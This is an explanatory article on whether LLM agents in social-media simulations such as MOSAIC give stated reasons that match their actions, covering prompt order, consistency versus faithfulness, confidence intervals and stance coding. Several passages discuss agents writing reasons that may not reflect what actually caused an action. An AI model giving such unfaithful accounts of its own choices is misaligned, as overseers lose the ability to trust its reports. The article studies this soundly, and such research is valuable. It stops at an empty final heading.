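# Do AI agents' stated reasons match their actions in social-media simulations?

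## How simulated social-media users choose actions and give reasons

A simulated social network is a computer model of a platform such as X, with software in place of the people. Researchers use these simulations to try out changes that would be slow, expensive or risky to test on a live platform, such as a new fact-checking system or a different order of posts in the feed. In older simulations, every user followed a few fixed rules, such as "share a post once three friends have shared it". In the last few years, many researchers have instead simulated users with large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The language model receives a description of a person and a page of posts, and replies with what that person would do.

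A language model that plays one user in this way is an *agent*, and the description of the user is its *persona*. Unlike a fixed rule, an agent can write a sentence explaining why it liked or reported a post. These sentences help explain a simulation's results only to the extent that they match the agents' actions. For example, if a story spreads through the network and most of the agents that shared it wrote that they agreed with it, the conclusion that agreement explains the spread depends on that match. How far anyone can check the match depends partly on when the model writes the reason and whether the researchers asked for one.

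### One turn

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network in which the agents' stated reasons did not always seem to match their actions. Its design is also a good example of how a turn works.

The program first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, which opens with the persona. Some MOSAIC personas restate a real person's survey answers, while others come from random draws over a bank of 23 multiple-choice questions about age, education, hobbies, politics and so on. By default, OpenAI's GPT-4o plays every agent, so two agents differ only in the text that the program gives the model and in some randomness in how the model picks its words.

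The model retains nothing between turns, so the program keeps a file of memories for each agent and copies the relevant ones into the prompt. In MOSAIC, relevance is importance multiplied by decay. Importance starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for each keyword in the memory from a fixed list that includes "angry", "friend" and "share". Decay starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for every day since the program last used the memory. The program drops any memory that scores below 0.3, so one with no keywords is dropped on the fifth day without use (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The model also occasionally writes a short reflection on the agent's recent behaviour, which the program includes in later prompts.

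The agent then sees its feed, which by default contains up to 15 posts from accounts it follows and 10 from accounts it doesn't. Each post appears with its number of likes, shares and comments and any warnings attached to it, such as a fact-checker's verdict or a correction from other users.

The prompt ends with a list of valid actions and an instruction to answer in JSON, a format that programs can read. The model picks one or more actions from the list. If the experimenters have turned on reasons, it also gives "a brief explanation of why you took this action" for each one. The program carries out the actions, updates the counts on the posts, stores everything in a database and adds new memories to the agent's file. Other agents may then see the results in their feeds.

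Suppose a feed contains a post claiming that garlic cures diabetes. The agent flags (reports) the post and writes, "I care about keeping my community safe." The database now holds an action (flag), a target (the garlic post) and a reason.

### Before or after the action

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token based on the prompt and all the tokens already in the reply, and it does not change earlier ones.

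This makes the order of the fields important. In MOSAIC's format, the action comes first, then the target, then the text of any comment, and finally the reason. When the model flags something, it has already written "flag" by the time it writes "I care about", so the written reason cannot have produced the flag. If anything, the flag influences the reason, since the model is writing a reason to go with it.

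A reason given after an action can still be correct. Something in the model's computation led to the word "flag", perhaps the danger of telling diabetics to eat garlic, and the model may then describe that cause correctly, much as a driver who brakes for a child can explain why afterwards.

One MOSAIC reply can hold several actions, so the reason for the first action is already written when the model picks the second, and could influence it. GPT-4o also starts its visible reply immediately, whereas newer "reasoning" models write a draft first, often hidden from the user. Their actions may come from that draft, regardless of the content or position of the visible reason. The feed prompt that Liu and colleagues print offers likes, shares, comments and ignoring, with community notes in some runs. Flags, the action in the example, are missing from that prompt, as are follows and unfollows, though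 all three appear in their diagram of the action space and in their results. Flags probably used the same format, but Liu and colleagues do not confirm this.

A reason that the model writes before the action can influence the choice, because the model reads it when choosing. But it may have no effect, since the persona and the feed are also in the prompt and might lead to the same flag without the reason.

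### Four designs

Other simulations put the reason in a different place than MOSAIC does, and some include no reason. In the persuasion experiments in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the model writes the reason first, in a separate step. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) did not ask for reasons in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. In *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024), an early system now mainly of historical interest, agents could follow one another without the language model being consulted.

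| Simulation | Main actions open to an agent | Where the reason goes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | like, share, comment, flag, follow, unfollow, ignore | same reply, after each action |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | post, comment, repost, quote, like, report, follow, unfollow, do nothing | separate call to the model, before the action |
| Li and colleagues | like, comment, repost, follow | no request for one |
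| Rossetti and colleagues | read and react, post, comment, reply, search, follow, post or share news | no request for one; one kind of follow bypasses the model |

MOSAIC's format gives one reason per action, so a researcher can compare the two and look for reasons that don't fit. It also takes little compute, because a single reply contains both the actions and the reasons. However, it can't show whether a reason influenced the choice. Since MOSAIC can turn the request for reasons on or off, a researcher could also run the same feeds with and without the request and see whether the mix of actions changes. That would measure the effect of asking for reasons, not the effect of any particular reason.

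In the persuasion testbed, one or two agents spend ten rounds trying to win the others over to their view of a policy statement, such as a carbon tax. Each decision takes two calls to the model. The first returns a rationale, which contains general thoughts (or, for a persuader, a strategy) and a list of proposed actions with the intent behind each. The program inserts this rationale into the second call, which returns the actions the agent takes. Researchers can therefore check whether agents take the actions they proposed, and whether the messages they post resemble the ones they planned. They could also delete the rationale before the second call, or replace it with another agent's, to see whether the actions change, a test that isn't possible when the model gives its reason after the action.

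However, the first call already contains proposed actions, so the model may make its decision there, and the second call may do little more than copy it. In that case, the rationale comes before the *execution* of the action, but it remains unclear whether the model settled on the reason or the choice first. The results section of *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* also describes a shorter rationale next to each executed action, so a single decision can have two explanations. Anyone who compares "the reason" with the action has to say which one they mean. Both rationales can also be compared with the agent's measured position. After every round, the program presents the policy statement as a multiple-choice question to each agent that is not a persuader, and calculates the agent's position from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.

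The 13,835 agents in Li and colleagues' simulation give no reasons that could be compared with their actions. The agents run on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, and read a feed of 40 posts at each of 20 steps. They act "by tool calling": the model returns the name of a function, such as the one for liking a post, and the program executes it. Li and colleagues write that each agent "performs cognitive reasoning" before it engages, but they do not prompt the agents to explain that reasoning, and the agents' memory, which covers the last five steps, holds only feeds and actions.

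The design can still uncover causes of behaviour without relying on agents' stated reasons. Li and colleagues placed two news posts at random positions in the feeds of one group of agents, and in first and third place in the feeds of another. The predicted number of engagements with news per step was 0.227 in the first group and 1.618 in the second. In the feeds that they did not rearrange, 70% of all engagements went to the top three posts, and a post in first place drew the same engagement whether it was news or not. Nobody asked these agents for their reasons, but they would probably have cited the content of the posts and not mentioned position, even though position strongly affected their engagement.

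Before comparing an agent's stated reason with its action, one has to make sure that the language model chose the action. Rossetti and colleagues' system is an extreme case. When an agent follows an account from a recommendation algorithm's shortlist, for example of accounts with many contacts in common, the program converts the shortlist's scores into probabilities and draws a name without using the model. If asked afterwards why the agent followed that account, the model would probably say something plausible about shared interests, even though it had no part in the choice. The model can be involved in other follows, because after an agent reacts to a post, a further prompt can ask whether it wants to follow or unfollow the author. Likes come from a prompt that allows only the answers YES, NO or NEUTRAL, with no room for a reason. Even the choice between posting and reading begins with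 an instruction to the model to "select a word randomly" from a list of actions. A persona's love of debate may well affect what the agent posts, but it would be a poor explanation of why the agent posted instead of reading.

### What could match, and what could fail to

The agent flagged the garlic post. Flags and unfollows count by default as *adverse actions*, which signal disapproval. Likes, shares, comments and follows count by default as *supportive actions*, although a comment can be hostile. Whether the agent's sentence, "I care about keeping my community safe", matches the flag depends on which aspect of the sentence is compared.

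*Sentiment* is the positive, neutral or negative tone of a text, whatever its topic. Software that scores tone would very likely rate the sentence as positive because it contains "care" and "safe".

*Stance* is the attitude expressed in a text towards a named target. The sentence is favourable towards the community. It is also hostile towards the post, but only in context, because it never mentions the post. A reader has to infer the hostility from what the post claimed. Inferring it from the flag would be circular, since the stance is supposed to be a check on the flag.

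A *stated motive* is the kind of reason an agent gives. Liu and colleagues' categories include agreement, social connection, personal interest, the value of the information and concern about misinformation. Concern about misinformation seems the right category here, though a coder in a hurry might see the word "community" and choose social connection.

A *mismatch* is a case in which the stance or the motive does not fit the action. The reason given for the garlic flag is cheerful in tone, but it fits the action because the agent disapproved of the post. A flag with the reason "This is excellent advice and I agree with every word" would be a mismatch. A researcher who looked only at sentiment would classify both reasons as positive, so both flags would seem equally odd.

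Two properties of stated reasoning are easy to confuse. Reasoning is *consistent* if it agrees with what the agent does, whatever caused the action. It is *faithful* if it describes what actually led to the action. Suppose that the garlic post carried a fact-checker's verdict of "false", and that the model would have flagged any post with that verdict, whatever its topic. The sentence about the community would then be consistent with the flag but unfaithful. The database entry would be the same if the agent's concern for the community had led to the flag, so a reader could not distinguish the two cases from the log.

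The order in which an agent writes its reason and its flag doesn't show whether the reason is faithful. A reason written after the flag can accurately report what led to it, and one written before may have had no influence on it. Liu and colleagues end their paper by calling for work on "the faithfulness of agentic reasoning" but don't define faithfulness. They compared the tone and motive of the reasons with the type of action, which is evidence about consistency rather than faithfulness.

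## What the MOSAIC simulation found about reasons and actions

Liu and colleagues built MOSAIC mainly to study misinformation. Their paper first appeared in April 2025, and they presented it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. They let false stories spread among the agents and compared three ways of moderating them: corrections from other users, verdicts from an outside fact-checker, and both together. All three reduced the spread of false content, and engagement also rose. The analysis of reasons is a smaller part of the paper, but it matters for the main experiments because a researcher who treats flags as the crowd's judgement that a post is false would want to know whether agents flag posts for that reason.

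The simulation had 161 agents and 4,249 posts, and GPT-4o ran at a default temperature of 1.0. At that setting, the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computed, so the same agent with the same feed could act differently on a second run. Much of that randomness averages out over thousands of actions, but some of the paper's numbers are based on fewer than ten actions.

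### Positive reasons for flags, unfollows and ignores

For each of MOSAIC's seven actions, Liu and colleagues report how many of the agents' reasons were positive, neutral or negative in sentiment, and which motives they expressed. They stress that the reason was positive for 13.5% of flags, 20% of unfollows and 77.8% of ignores.

These percentages do not look comparable once converted into counts. The counts of positive reasons and the intervals below are calculated from the published figures.

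| Action | Times taken | Positive reasons | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1,126 | 152 | 13.5% | 12–16% |
| Unfollow | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4–62% |
| Ignore | 9 | 7 | 77.8% | 45–94% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage. If *x* of *n* reasons are positive, *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

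The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable for small samples. For one unfollow out of five, it gives an interval of −15% to 55%, even though the unfollow rate can't be negative.

The unfollow result comes from a single sentence written by one agent. With only five unfollows, one fewer positive reason would have made the figure 0%, and one more would have made it 40%. That is too few to tell whether positive reasons for unfollowing are rare or common.

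The nine ignores are slightly more informative. Even the bottom of the interval is 45%, so positive reasons for ignoring a post are probably not rare in this simulation. But these reasons probably don't conflict with the action, because ignoring a post is neither supportive nor adverse. For example, "Lovely recipe, but I don't cook" has a positive tone and is a sensible reason to ignore a recipe.

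Nine is also a suspiciously small number of ignored posts. A feed holds up to 25 posts, so 161 agents could see about 4,000 posts in a single round, and they surely ignored more than nine. Most likely, agents usually ignored a post by leaving it out of their reply, and the nine are the cases in which the model wrote "ignore" and gave a reason. If so, they are an unusual sample of the posts that agents ignored, and nobody knows what the agents would have said about the rest.

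Roughly one flag in seven came with a reason that Liu and colleagues count as positive. The sample of flags is large, and chance alone can't explain this result.

The true uncertainty range is probably wider than 12–16%, because the Wilson formula assumes that the 1,126 flags are independent. The 161 agents flagged about seven posts each on average, and an agent's reasons are likely to resemble one another because they come from the same persona and overlapping memories. For example, twenty agents with cheerful personas could have written all 152 positive reasons if each flagged seven or eight posts.

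Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 1,126 flags would count as about 400 independent ones (1,126 / 2.8), and the interval would widen to about 10–17%. Many agents flagging the same few posts would widen it further. The share would still be well above zero and well below half.

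So a minority of flags came with positive reasons. Some of those 152 reasons may fit their flags, as the cheerful reason for the garlic flag did, while others may praise the post that the agent reported, which would be a mismatch. There could also be mismatches among the other 974 flags. For example, an agent might flag a news report and write "This is heartbreaking, and everyone needs to see it", which is a negative reason that doesn't fit the flag. The share of flags with ill-fitting reasons could therefore be higher or lower than 13.5%.

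Reading the 152 reasons alongside the posts would show how many of them praise what the agent flagged. It is unclear how the reasons were labelled. A person, a sentiment program or another language model could have done it, and each makes different errors that a careful estimate would have to correct for. Liu and colleagues have released the simulation software, which may or may not include the labelling step.

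It particularly matters whether the labeller saw the action, because seeing it could make reasons and actions seem to fit better than the wording of the reasons alone would suggest. For example, a labeller who reads "I care about keeping my community safe" next to the word "flag" may call it negative, knowing that the agent was objecting to something, but would probably call the sentence positive if they saw it alone.

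### Starting from the reason instead of the action

The 13.5% is the share of flags for which agents gave a positive reason. One can also calculate the share of positive reasons that went with a supportive action. The two figures can differ a lot because agents took some actions far more often than others.

About 95% of the positive reasons go with likes, shares, comments or follows, and about 96% of the negative reasons go with flags or unfollows. Liu and colleagues don't report these figures, which come from multiplying the percentages in each row of their published table by the number of actions.

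This recount also includes the 152 flags with positive reasons. Adding the one unfollow and seven ignores gives 160 positive reasons without a supportive action. The table has roughly 3,000 positive reasons with a supportive action, so the 160 are only about 5% of all positive reasons.

The 95% partly reflects how common supportive actions were. Likes, shares, comments and follows make up at least 70% of all the actions in the table, so if the reasons had been shuffled at random among the actions, at least 70% of the positive ones would still have been paired with a supportive action. Using tone to predict the action improves on that baseline, but there was limited room for improvement.

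The figure for negative reasons is much stronger evidence. Flags and unfollows make up at most 30% of all actions, so randomly shuffling the reasons would pair at most 30% of the negative ones with a flag or unfollow. In the recount, 96% were paired that way. Some of the remaining 4% may also fit their actions, because comments count as supportive by default, so a hostile comment with a hostile reason would be counted as a mismatch.

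In this simulation, the tone of a reason was a good guide to the type of action it went with. This fits better with the claim that agents' reasons usually match their actions, with flags as the main exception worth examining. It is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the two are disconnected.

MOSAIC's agents give their reasons after their actions, so the close fit between the two doesn't show that the reasons caused the actions. Once the model has written "flag", a negative sentence is a natural way to continue. The agents would look just as consistent if they had chosen their actions on some other basis and then written reasons in a matching tone.

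The 13.5% is a concern for researchers who read a log of flags to learn why agents objected, because it applies to every batch of flags. Guessing the type of action from the reasons alone would rarely produce a wrong answer, at least with similar agents and a similar mix of actions.

### The 21.4% agreement between posts and reasons

Liu and colleagues also compared the sentiment of each reason with that of the post the agent was reacting to, and found that they agreed in 21.4% of cases. This comparison leaves out the agent's action, so the low agreement doesn't show a gap between stated reasons and actions.

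Sensible reactions often differ in tone from the post. An agent that flags the cheerful garlic post may write something worried, and an agent that shares a gloomy post about a hospital closure may write, "I'm so glad someone is finally talking about this." Each reason fits the action, but its sentiment is the opposite of the post's. If every case were like these, posts and reasons would agree in sentiment 0% of the time, even though every reason fit its action.

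The figure also lacks a baseline. With three categories, one might expect 33% agreement by chance, which would make 21.4% look worse than guessing. But chance agreement is 33% only if the posts or the reasons are spread evenly over the three categories. In general, it is the sum, over the categories, of the share of posts in the category times the share of reasons in it:

chance agreement = (positive posts × positive reasons) + (neutral posts × neutral reasons) + (negative posts × negative reasons).

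The table below uses invented numbers to show how far the baseline can move. It combines three mixes of posts with one set of reasons, of which 75% are positive, 5% neutral and 20% negative.

| Posts: positive / neutral / negative | Agreement by chance | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 70% / 20% | 15% | 35% |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 23.5% | 45% |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 48.5% | 75% |

In the first row, for example, chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.15, or 15%. An observed agreement of 21.4% would be somewhat better than chance in the first row, slightly worse in the second and far worse in the third.

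The last column also matters because if 70% of the posts are neutral and only 5% of the reasons are, most neutral posts must get a reason with a different sentiment, however the agents behave. In the first row, agreement can't exceed 35%, so 21.4% would be more than half the maximum.

A network full of dryly written news stories could resemble the first row, because people rarely give a neutral reason for liking or flagging something, and language models imitating people probably don't either. We can't tell whether 21.4% is high or low without knowing the actual mix of posts and reasons. Even then, the figure would measure whether agents echo the mood of what they read, not whether their reasons match their actions.

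### Motives and popularity

According to their abstract, Liu and colleagues explore whether agents' reasoning "truly aligns with their collective engagement patterns". They report a gap between individual agents' stated reasons and their actions. They also make a separate claim about collective behavior, concluding that the motives agents state do not predict which users and posts become popular.

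The second claim could be true even if every reason fitted its action. For example, if two agents like one post about cycling and sixty like another, and all of them write that they agree with the post they liked, then every reason fits. But the stated motive is the same for both posts, so it can't explain why the second got thirty times as many likes.

A post's popularity also depends on things that agents may never mention, such as how many feeds it appeared in and how high up it was. In Li and colleagues' simulation, moving news posts to the top of the feed raised engagement with them about sevenfold. MOSAIC's agents can see how many likes and shares a post already has, and Liu and colleagues suspect that agents copy earlier ones. If so, a small early lead could grow into a large one while the agents all give interest in the topic as their reason.

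So the claim is plausible, but the tests Liu and colleagues report don't establish it. One, a chi-square test on personas, compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected if the categories were unrelated. It could show, for instance, that teachers are more common among popular users than among users in general. The other, an analysis of variance (ANOVA) on topics, compares averages between groups. It could show that posts about health get more engagement than posts about sport.

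Neither test uses stated motives as a predictor. Both concern who the users are and what the posts are about. Even if popularity were unrelated to both, posts whose early readers cite the value of the information could still spread further than posts whose early readers cite social connection, and neither test would detect it.

To test the motives directly, a researcher could take the first ten reasons agents gave for engaging with each post, count how many expressed each motive, and check whether those counts help forecast later engagement. The test should use only early reasons because agents give reasons only for actions they take, so a popular post accumulates more reasons of every kind. Counting all of them would amount to using a post's popularity to predict its popularity. The test would also need to account for the size of the poster's following, since a post that reaches more agents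 will usually attract more engagement whatever their motives.

### The comparison with 204 people

Liu and colleagues also compared their agents with 204 people. With personas based on real survey answers, researchers can check whether an agent behaves like the person it is meant to represent. This comparison matters for the moderation experiments because a fact-checking system that works on agents is of little use if people react to posts differently.

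However, the comparison of behaviour does not test whether reasons fit actions. An agent could like and flag the same posts as its human counterpart but give an unrelated reason for each choice. An agent could also behave unlike any real person, for example by flagging every post about politics, and still give a fitting reason each time.

The comparison also doesn't show whether 13.5% is high. People who flag a post may also give a warm reason, such as protecting their neighbours, which a sentiment program would score as positive. To find out whether agents give positive reasons for flags more often than people do, researchers would have to show both groups the same posts, ask for a reason after each action, and have the same labeller classify all the reasons without knowing who wrote them. If people gave positive reasons for their flags just as often, the 13.5% would not be evidence of a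 defect specific to language models.

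## Sentiment, stance and motive as measures of mismatch

Suppose a sentiment program labels an agent's reason for a flag as positive. To conclude that the agent's words conflict with its action, one has to assume three things:

1. The program read the tone correctly.
2. The tone shows the agent's attitude to the post.
3. A flag expresses a negative attitude to the post.

If all three are true, the agent spoke well of a post and reported it anyway. Liu and colleagues make roughly this argument about the positive reasons for flags. They extend it to unfollowing, which they call "intuitively a negative reaction towards other users", and to ignoring. But each assumption fails in ordinary cases.

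### Cases that break the argument

Tone is hard to judge, even for people. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) asked crowd workers to label the tone of more than 4,000 tweets, and they describe which kinds of text caused difficulty. Someone who mocks an opponent may be in a positive mood but have a negative attitude. A tweet that asks God to keep the casualties low uses kind words about a terrible event. Annotators were told to judge the language rather than the event, which makes the prayer positive. Under that rule, an agent that flags a dangerous post and writes "I hope everyone stays safe" would also count as positive, but it might not under another. The share of flags with positive reasons therefore depends partly on the labeling rule.

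A program can also read the tone of a reason correctly but report a false mismatch because the tone is about something other than the post. The agent that flagged the garlic post to keep its community safe expressed warmth toward the community. The reverse can happen with likes. Suppose a user posts that her father has died, and an agent likes the post and writes, "This is heartbreaking." Comparing tone with action would show a mismatch, because the reason is negative and a like counts as supportive. But the reason expresses sadness about the death and sympathy for the daughter, and people often like such posts out of sympathy.

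In other cases, the tone is about the post or its author, but the assumption about the action is wrong. An agent might unfollow a photographer and write, "Her pictures are wonderful, but I want this feed to be local news." Neither that nor ignoring a recipe because one doesn't cook expresses disapproval. Conversely, a comment counts as supportive by default, even when both the comment and its reason are hostile.

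Flags are less ambiguous, since reporting a post normally means that something is wrong with it. But an agent can agree with a post's message and still have a good reason to flag it, such as "I agree with every word, but she has posted his home address".

An agent may like a post to stay on good terms with its author, without necessarily endorsing what the post claims. In MOSAIC, social connection made up 33.6% of the motives for likes, and agreement only 23.6%.

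### How far tone and stance come apart

Two studies of human writing suggest that these cases are common enough to matter, at least when people argue about politics.

Mohammad and colleagues collected labels for tweets' tone and their stance towards one of five targets, such as atheism or Hillary Clinton. They then tested how well they could infer stance if they knew the tone perfectly. For each target, they turned positive tweets into "favour" and negative ones into "against", or the reverse if that worked better. They scored the result with an F-score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

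Averaged over the five targets, the perfect tone labels scored 53.1, while always guessing the most common stance for each target scored 40.1. When Mohammad and colleagues pooled the tweets instead, the tone labels scored 57.2 and the guess scored 65.2. So tone carries some information about stance, but relying on it can score lower than always guessing the most common stance for each target.

Tone was much less useful when a tweet expressed an opinion about someone or something other than the target. In the pooled data, its score was 33.3 for these tweets, compared with 65.3 for tweets with an opinion about the target. These indirect tweets made up 27% of the tweets against the target and 5% of those in favour. If agents write the same way, tone will be least reliable for adverse actions such as flags, because an agent can object to a post by talking about the people it might hurt.

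Bestvater and Monroe (2022), in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, hand-labelled two collections of tweets for both tone and stance. One was about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration, and the other was about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Topic | Correlation between tone and stance | Opposing tweets with a positive tone | Negative tweets that approved |
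|---|---|---|---|
| Women's March | 0.44 | 494 of 2,647 (19%) | 3,723 of 5,876 (63%) |
| Kavanaugh | 0.03 | 391 of 1,672 (23%) | 1,467 of 2,748 (53%) |

About a fifth of the people who opposed the march or the nomination did so in positive language, for example by praising the woman who had accused Kavanaugh. In MOSAIC, 13.5% of flags came with positive reasons. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because political tweets are not explanations of flags. Still, the tweets show that this share of texts can be positive even when every author disapproves of the target.

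A more accurate sentiment program would not solve this. Bestvater and Monroe trained BERT, an earlier language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, on the tone labels of the Kavanaugh tweets. It scored 0.954 out of 1 at predicting tone but 0.582 at predicting stance, which is not much better than guessing. The same model trained on stance labels scored 0.938 at predicting stance. Conservatives were far more likely than liberals to support Kavanaugh, but that relationship disappeared when Bestvater and Monroe measured support by tone.

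### Coding stance and motive

A better check is to have a person or a language model code the agent's stance and motive directly. The coder needs a named target, which is the post for a flag, like or share, and the account for a follow or unfollow. As the post about the dead father shows, it also helps to code the stance towards the author of a liked post.

Mohammad and colleagues' questions about tweets would need few changes to apply to agents' stated reasons. Their annotators marked each tweet as supporting the target, opposing it, being neutral towards it or giving no clue. A second question asked whether the tweet's opinion was about the target or something else. Annotators chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of tweets, so the "no clue" option matters more. It fits a reason such as "I had to do something."

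The coder should see the post and the reason, but not the action. Deleting the action from the record isn't enough, because agents write reasons that name it, such as "I'm flagging this because it's dangerous". A script can replace such words with a neutral phrase like "I'm acting on this". The coder also needs the original post, not another model's summary of it. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026), one language model wrote background on each tweet to help another model label its stance. Although it was instructed not to interpret the tweet, some of the background contained words that revealed a stance, which seems to be part of why the labels became less accurate on datasets about people.

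Coders need to record a motive's direction as well as its type, because a label like "information value" isn't enough to tell whether the motive fits the action. In MOSAIC, "information value" is the most common motive for flags (48.8%) and the second most common for follows (24.4%), presumably because it covers both "this is unreliable" and "this is useful". "Agreement" is the most common motive for unfollows, where it probably means a lack of agreement.

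Coders should also be able to record more than one motive per reason. MOSAIC's published figures suggest that some of its reasons had several. "Agreement" makes up 50% of the motives for five unfollows, which is impossible if each unfollow has only one motive but would fit three labels out of six.

The researcher then has to decide which combinations count as conflicts, and should do so before seeing how often each one occurs. Otherwise it is too easy to invent an excuse for any awkward case, or to find a conflict in any cheerful one. The rules might look like this:

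| Action | Conflict | Not a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | favours the post and gives no separate ground for reporting it | warm words about the people the flag protects |
| Unfollow | wants to see more from the account | likes the account but wants a shorter feed |
| Like or share | opposes the post and gives no other purpose | sympathy with the author; sharing to warn others |
| Follow | dislikes the account and gives no other purpose | wants to keep an eye on an opponent |
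| Comment | stance in the reason differs from stance in the comment itself | a hostile reason for a hostile comment |
| Ignore | states an intention to act on the post | likes the post but has nothing to add |

Reasons that don't indicate an action belong in a separate "undetermined" group, because counting them as matches would make the agents look more consistent than the evidence shows. Some of this work would be unnecessary if each reason ended in a decision tag, a fixed line such as "DECISION: flag" that a program can compare with the action.

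### Checking the coders

At least two people should independently code a sample of the reasons, to check whether different coders reach the same answers using the same rules. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure of this when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two coders each read the same 200 reasons for flags. Each marks 20 as conflicts, but they agree on only 10 of those. They also agree that 170 are not conflicts, so their overall agreement is high, at 180 out of 200 (90%), even though each coder rejected half of the conflicts the other found.

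Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the chance agreement, calculated as for the sentiment of posts and reasons. Both coders in the example label 10% of reasons as conflicts and 90% as non-conflicts, so *p*ₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

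Real coding projects have the same problem. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 text-coding tasks from political science, each with 100 texts. All three independently coded every text, and they measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two coders. On whether a text concerned commercial issues, they agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37. On whether a text used emotive rhetoric, alpha was −0.02, which is no better than chance and suggests that emotional tone is not easy to code.

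Their coders had no training and worked from instructions reconstructed from published articles, so a trained team would probably agree more. Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for one task, adding sharper definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The rules for flags and unfollows above would need the same kind of detail.

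High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right. If both treat every mention of "community" as praise for the post, kappa will be high even though the labels are wrong. After labeling independently, coders should discuss a few dozen cases, including some on which they agreed.

### Language models as coders

A simulation can produce thousands of reasons, more than most teams want to read, so researchers will be tempted to have a language model label them. Recent models do this about as consistently as people do. On the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues agreed most with one another, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and all 13 models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the people averaged 0.28 and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

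Few of those tasks were about stance, but two smaller checks were. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled whether each of 40 statements supported or opposed a position. In 150 of 160 comparisons, a language model's label was at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student's label was. However, all four students gave the same label to only 37.5% of the statements, so their consensus is a weak standard for judging the model.

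In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the Russo-Ukrainian war, a language model agreed with two human labellers somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The two people labelled the stance in 150 news sentences with a kappa of 0.77 between them. The model's kappa was 0.62 with one of them and 0.58 with the other.

These averages don't show how much accuracy varies with a text's difficulty, which matters for flags. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) gave each pair of text and target a difficulty score. A text scores higher if, for example, it doesn't name the target, expresses its stance indirectly or has a tone that differs from its stance. Their data included the 1,249 tweets that Mohammad and colleagues had set aside for testing. Among texts that took a stance, accuracy fell from 76% on the easiest group to 61% on the middle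 group and 32% on the hardest.

The models also made different errors as the texts got harder. They answered "against" too often on easier texts but tended to answer "none" on the hardest, where they gave that label to 68 of 87 opposing tweets. The reason given for the garlic flag has most of the features that make a text hard, so a model would quite likely find no stance in it.

The bias towards "against" would distort the comparison between actions. If a model wrongly labels a reason as hostile to the post, a flag will seem to match the reason and a like will seem to contradict it, so the model could miss real mismatches among the flags and add false ones among the likes.

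Niu and Zhang tried more than a dozen prompting techniques, including worked examples, passages from Wikipedia and debates between several copies of the model. None beat the 58.3% accuracy of a plain instruction on the hardest tweets, and worked examples lowered it to 47.1%. The newest models they tested were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, and current models may well do better. But greater ability did not reliably help in their tests. GPT-4o was more accurate overall than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but it answered "none" more often on one set of hard tweets (84% against 55%).

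It makes sense to use several models and look at where they disagree. In Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders as on texts where the coders all agreed. Researchers can therefore send the reasons the models disagree on to people first. People should also read a random sample, because several models can make the same mistake.

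The coding models should ideally differ from the one that played the agents, because a model such as GPT-4o might accept its own explanations more readily than another model's. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) raises another risk, that models used as stance coders may be politically slanted. A left-leaning model may code the reasons of conservative personas less accurately than those of liberal ones, and the error would look like a difference between the agents.

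### Reporting the result

For each type of action, researchers should report how often the stated reason conflicts with the action, fits it or can't be classified, with a confidence interval for each percentage. MOSAIC's agents shared posts 1,382 times and unfollowed accounts five times, so a single percentage for all actions would reflect the sharing and show almost nothing about the unfollowing. If the true percentage of unfollows with conflicting reasons were around 20%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points would require about 60 unfollows.

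Some reasons will remain ambiguous under any set of rules. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for these instead of forcing a decision. Counting every ambiguous reason as a "no" gives the lower end, and counting every one as a "yes" gives the upper end. For instance, if people read all 1,126 of MOSAIC's flags and found 30 clear conflicts and 40 ambiguous cases (invented numbers), the share of conflicts would be between 2.7% and 6.2%. This range reflects uncertainty about what the reasons mean, which adds to the uncertainty from the limited number of flags that the confidence interval reflects.

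### Ignored posts

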